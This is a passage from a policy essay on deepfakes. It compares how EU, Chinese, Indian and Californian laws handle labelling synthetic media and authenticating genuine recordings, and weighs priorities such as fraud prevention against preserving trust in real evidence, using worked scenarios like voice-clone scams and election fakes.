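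If a detector wrongly flagged a real recording, the platform would attach the "suspected" notice to it, and anyone who wanted to deny the recording could cite that notice.

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026. Services that make realistic synthetic media must label it and attach permanent metadata where feasible, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare such content and then verify what users declare. The amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. Like the Chinese rules, they require labels on synthetic media but do not require authentication of genuine recordings.

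California's AI Transparency Act will eventually do both. Since 2 August 2026, generators with more than a million monthly users have had to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They must also offer users an optional visible label.

*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) sets the later duties. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data, show users whether it indicates an AI system or a camera, and not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default embed a record of the manufacturer, device, date and time, though users can turn this off. LexBlog cites an analysis that regulators could enforce the duty on manufacturers more easily because there are few of them.

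The rule that platforms may not knowingly strip digital signatures could expose anonymous witnesses, because the law defines a digital signature as identifying the user or entity behind it. If editing software signed a witness's clip in her name without her noticing, she could not rely on the platform to remove the signature.

The California duties may also change. In August the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would apply the law to smaller generators and drop the option of a visible label.

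| Law | Start of duties | Marks synthetic media? | Vouches for genuine recordings? | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026; December for marking by older systems | Yes | No | None under this Act |
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes | No | Check metadata and add notices |
| India's amended IT Rules | February 2026 | Yes | No | Ask users, check and label; remove unlawful content faster |
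| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026 to January 2028 | Yes | Yes, on new devices from 2028 | Show provenance and keep it, from 2027 |

### Putting direct deception first

The main argument for prioritizing direct deception is that its victims can usually say what happened to them. Arup knows how much it lost, and Network Rail knows how many trains it delayed. A government can set a target for reducing such losses and later check whether the target was met. Preventing deception could also protect genuine recordings, because viewers have less reason to doubt a recording if few fakes reach them.

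Videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, had over 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. During China's 2025 National People's Congress, he said that the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation had become a major area of illegal infringement, but he was not comparing this harm with the loss of trust. The Commission's June notice about the Code also stresses deception, but it doesn't argue that trust matters less.

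A weakness of this position is that governments may favour the harms that are easiest to count. The cost of a fraudulent payment appears in a company's accounts, but a reporter who drops a true story because she can't authenticate a video leaves no comparable record. Provenance and watermarking also can't prevent some of the most easily counted deceptions, such as a transfer ordered on a private video call.

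### Putting genuine evidence first

Rini considers it more dangerous for recordings to stop serving as a check on testimony than for people to believe fakes, and Persily worries more about people dismissing real evidence. Both concerns suggest policy should first help people prove that genuine recordings are genuine. Courts need such proof, and so do voters who want to hold a politician to something she said on camera.

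Goldstein and Lohn (2024) argue in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* that a detector that catches most deepfakes still leaves a guilty politician an excuse, because she can say that a real video of her is one of the fakes it missed. They think proving that videos are authentic is more promising than proving that others are fake, although the equipment for authenticating videos has to become common first.

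Goldstein and Lohn also consider when a politician would choose to lie about a recording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gains three points in the polls if nobody disproves her false denial and loses four if someone does. With a 30 percent chance of exposure, lying would gain her 0.9 points on average. If signatures raise that chance to 60 percent, she would lose 1.2 points on average and may decide not to lie. Signing could therefore prevent false denials even if few voters ever open a signed record, as long as journalists do.

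A politician can reduce the risk by letting someone else make the claim. Suppose an anonymous supporter's denial would gain her only two points if no one disproved it, and lose her half a point if someone did. At the same 60 percent chance of exposure, she could still expect to gain 0.5 points. Signing might therefore lead to fewer denials from politicians and more from their supporters.

Another argument for this position comes from a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* The simulated population's score rose when people accepted reliable news and fell when they accepted misinformation. Misinformation was rare in the model, as studies suggest it is in most people's news. Under those conditions, small increases in the acceptance of reliable news improved the score more than ending belief in misinformation.

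An example with invented numbers shows why. Someone sees 1,000 news items, 20 of them false, and accepts 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. She accepts 588 true items and 6 false ones, so her score is 582. If she accepted no false items, her score would rise to 588. If she instead accepted 61 percent of the true items, it would rise to about 592.

The result depends on misinformation staying rare. If 200 of the 1,000 items were false, ending belief in them would add 60 points, while raising acceptance of the true items by one percentage point would add only 8. The example also treats accepting a false item and rejecting a true one as equally harmful. With 20 false items, ending deception would do more good than the one-point increase if the first error were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the second. A fraudulent payment request easily meets that threshold,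 though a typical news story may not.

The simulation is therefore a good reason not to judge news policy only by how many fakes people reject, but it does not show that signing would raise acceptance of reliable news in particular. In Trattner and colleagues' experiment, provenance records raised trust in low-trust outlets slightly more than in high-trust ones.

### Using other tools against deception

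Policymakers could also treat deception as the more urgent harm and still think marks are the wrong response. A company can require a second person to approve large payments, a bank can delay a first transfer to a new account, and a parent can hang up and call a child back on a known number. Legislators can ban the production of sexual deepfakes and require platforms to remove them. Policymakers could then keep provenance mainly for evidence, where people have time to examine it.

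Many of these measures also work against ordinary deception. A payment check that would have stopped the Arup transfers might also have stopped the email fraud at FACC. The measures don't depend on criminals using a generator that adds marks, and they won't become outdated when generators improve.

Ferrara's plan, which would sign high-value material first, comes closest to this position. But it also covers financial authorisations, and signing those uses provenance to guard against deception.

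This position is weakest in open channels, where strangers can post what they like. A call-back procedure could not have helped officials in Daejeon, who had to judge a stranger's picture of a wolf while a search was under way. Procedures also leave the checking to potential victims, who may be frightened or in a hurry. Removing fakes from platforms avoids that burden, but only works after someone has found them.

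### Avoiding alarm

Warnings can create the doubt they are meant to prevent, so some researchers advise governments and the media to be careful how they talk about deepfakes. Goldstein and Lohn recommend avoiding "AI threat inflation", and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. Habgood-Coote's argument that faked recordings are an old problem also supports a calmer response.

This advice still allows marks, but it favours invisible watermarks that platforms and fact-checkers can read over notices that constantly remind viewers of AI. It also favours warnings about particular fakes over reminders that anything could be fake. Goldstein and Lohn want public education to help people tell real from fake, rather than make them more sceptical of everything. They suggest teaching people how false denials work and getting them used to checking claims against reliable sources. They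 also urge news outlets to verify recordings carefully, because once an outlet has published a deepfake, later claims that its footage is fake become more believable.

In January 2024, Goldstein and Lohn suspected that alarm about deepfakes made people more sceptical rather than more discerning, but noted that few studies had tested this directly. Later experiments support this suspicion, though the effects were often small.

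Too little alarm can also be harmful. A parent who doesn't know that criminals can clone voices has no reason to call back and check. A warning is easier to defend when it describes a specific risk and tells people what they can do about it.

### Comparing the positions

The positions can be combined, and Goldstein and Lohn hold parts of two of them. But the positions lead to different priorities when money or political attention is limited. The table compares them on the same criteria.

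| Position | Size of the harm it targets | Strength of the evidence | How far marks or signatures can reduce it | Side effects on the other harm | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception first | Large for some victims; the total is uncertain | Strong for individual cases, weak for totals | Partly in public, hardly at all in private calls | Wrong labels cast doubt on genuine recordings | False beliefs often, money less often |
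| Genuine evidence first | Unknown, possibly large | Fair that denials can work, weak on lasting loss of trust | Potentially a lot for signed recordings, little today | Viewers may mistake a signature for proof that a story is true | A dropped case may be hard to revive |
| Other tools against deception | The same as for deception first | The same for the harm; little measurement of the tools | The tools mostly don't need them | Call-backs cause little doubt; removal can hit genuine recordings | The same as for deception first |
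| Avoiding alarm | Usually a few percentage points of added doubt per warning | Good for immediate effects, weak for lasting ones | Quiet marks add little alarm, frequent labels may add more | People may become easier to deceive | Probably, if warnings are occasional |

Size is the hardest criterion to apply. Deception has rough figures, such as the FBI's total for AI-related complaints, but trust erosion has no comparable figure. This could mean that trust erosion does little damage or that nobody has found a way to measure the damage, so having a dollar figure only for deception does not show that deception is the larger harm.

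Screening advertisements for watermarks might prevent more fraud than the example of a private call suggests, because investment fraud accounts for about four-fifths of the AI-related losses that the FBI assigned to a crime type. The savings are unknown because nobody has counted how many of the losses involved a deepfake, or how many of those deepfakes were watermarked.

Watermarks and signatures partly offset each other's side effects. In the earlier arithmetic, watermarking half of all fakes restored about half of the credibility that unsigned recordings lost when most genuine ones were signed. A government that plans to make signing common therefore has a reason to improve watermarking first, even if it cares mainly about genuine evidence. The benefit would be smaller if the most convincing fakes came from generators that don't add watermarks.

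Governments also have to consider whether they can undo the policy. A platform can change a label overnight if it turns out to mislead people. A signing default built into millions of phones would be much slower to change, and no later update could remove a name from files already shared. This is a reason to be more cautious about requirements for cameras than for generators or platforms.

### A cloned voice on the phone

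A scammer using a cloned voice can call a mother, pretend to be her daughter, claim to have been arrested and ask for money. The EU's marking duty covers synthetic speech, but a mark helps only if something checks the call for it. The Code's spoken disclaimer won't help, because a scammer won't play it. California's platform duties exclude telecommunications services.

Someone who puts deception first might want phone companies to scan calls for cloned voices. A watermark detector would rarely flag a genuine call but would miss voices from generators that add no mark. A forensic detector, which looks for traces of AI rather than a mark, could catch more of these voices but would also raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million calls use a cloned voice, and the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of genuine calls. It would flag about 10,000 genuine calls, so fewer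 than one warning in 100 would be right. People would soon ignore the warnings or start to doubt their own relatives. According to Slaughter and May, the Code leaves forensic detection optional because the technology is not yet mature.

Calling the daughter back solves the problem more simply. If she answers from her office, the mother knows the call was a fraud, and if the daughter really has been arrested, a call to the police station may confirm it. Neither check depends on how good the clone was. But callers in these scams try to keep victims on the line, so the mother needs to have decided beforehand what she would do.

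Proving genuine recordings authentic would help little here, because families don't digitally sign their phone calls. Advice to avoid alarm should also make an exception for warnings about cloned voices. Such a warning may make some people doubt genuine calls, but they can usually settle the doubt by calling back, and the warning can include that advice.

### A fake video days before a vote

Suppose a fake news bulletin, much like the one in Ireland in 2025, shows a candidate withdrawing three days before an election. Under EU law, a rival campaign that made the video would have to label it, but a private supporter would not. The generator's provider would have to mark the video in either case. The marking duty also covers open-source systems, but regulators would struggle to enforce it against someone who had removed the marking code from a copy on their own computer.

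People who put deception first would want platforms to find the mark and label the video at once. Suppose 200,000 people see it and half would believe it without a label. If everyone noticed a label as effective as the best one in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, about 74,000 would still believe the video. If only half noticed it, about 87,000 would. Even with a label, the candidate would still need a correction that reached most voters.

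Signatures would help if the broadcaster signed all of its bulletins, because reporters and platforms could then quickly tell from the missing signature that the video had not come from the broadcaster.

Rapid removal might stop the fake sooner, but it could also help liars. If a genuine recording of the candidate taking a bribe appeared on the same day and she called it a deepfake, a platform with only a few hours to decide might remove it before anyone could authenticate it. Even if the platform restored it a week later, people would already have voted. The person demanding removal should therefore have to give specific reasons for thinking the recording is fake, and journalists should be able to keep a copy.

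The risk of alarm is a reason for election officials to correct specific fakes rather than issue general warnings. A general warning about deepfakes could make voters doubt the bribery recording as well as the bulletin. A statement that the bulletin is fake and the candidate is still running corrects the false belief without suggesting anything about other videos. Officials could prepare before the campaign by agreeing with broadcasters and platforms on who will confirm such facts.

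### A genuine video of police violence

Suppose a bystander films an officer beating a man and posts the video from an old phone. The police department says the video could be AI-generated, a denial much like the Spanish foreign minister's about the images from Catalonia.

Marking synthetic media does little to help this bystander, because a missing watermark is weak evidence that footage is real. Marking rules could make her position worse if she used an AI tool to blur other witnesses' faces. Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines lists blurring both among the edits that need a mark and among those that don't. If the tool added a mark, the police could cite it to support their claim.

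Signing would help a bystander with a new phone more than one with an old phone. Under California's 2028 rule, the group with phones that sign would grow each year, and unsigned video would gradually look more suspicious. The table shows how this might happen if a fifth of phone videos became signed each year. It assumes the same viewer as the earlier arithmetic, who believes that 30 percent of recordings are fake and that half of the fakes pass her inspection.

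| Years after signing begins | Genuine phone videos signed (%) | Credibility of an unsigned video that passes inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.47 |

The loss is small at first and largest in the final year. A government that reviewed the policy after one or two years could conclude that witnesses with unsigned videos lose little, just before the loss became serious. A better review would directly test how viewers and juries treat unsigned videos, and include people with old phones.

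Reserving provenance for evidence would mean giving the witness help, such as an archive that signs her original file on arrival. A court could then require the police to give a specific reason for their claim, as Dashti proposes. This would protect the video's value in court better than its reputation online, where people could repeat the claim without giving a reason.

The media would influence how far that claim spread. Goldstein and Lohn suggest that news organisations plan in advance how to report unverified claims that a recording is fake. In this case, a newspaper could report that the police had offered no evidence, describe what its own reporters had confirmed and keep the unsupported claim out of the headline. It would still have to publish any real evidence of fakery, because the bystander's video might be fake.
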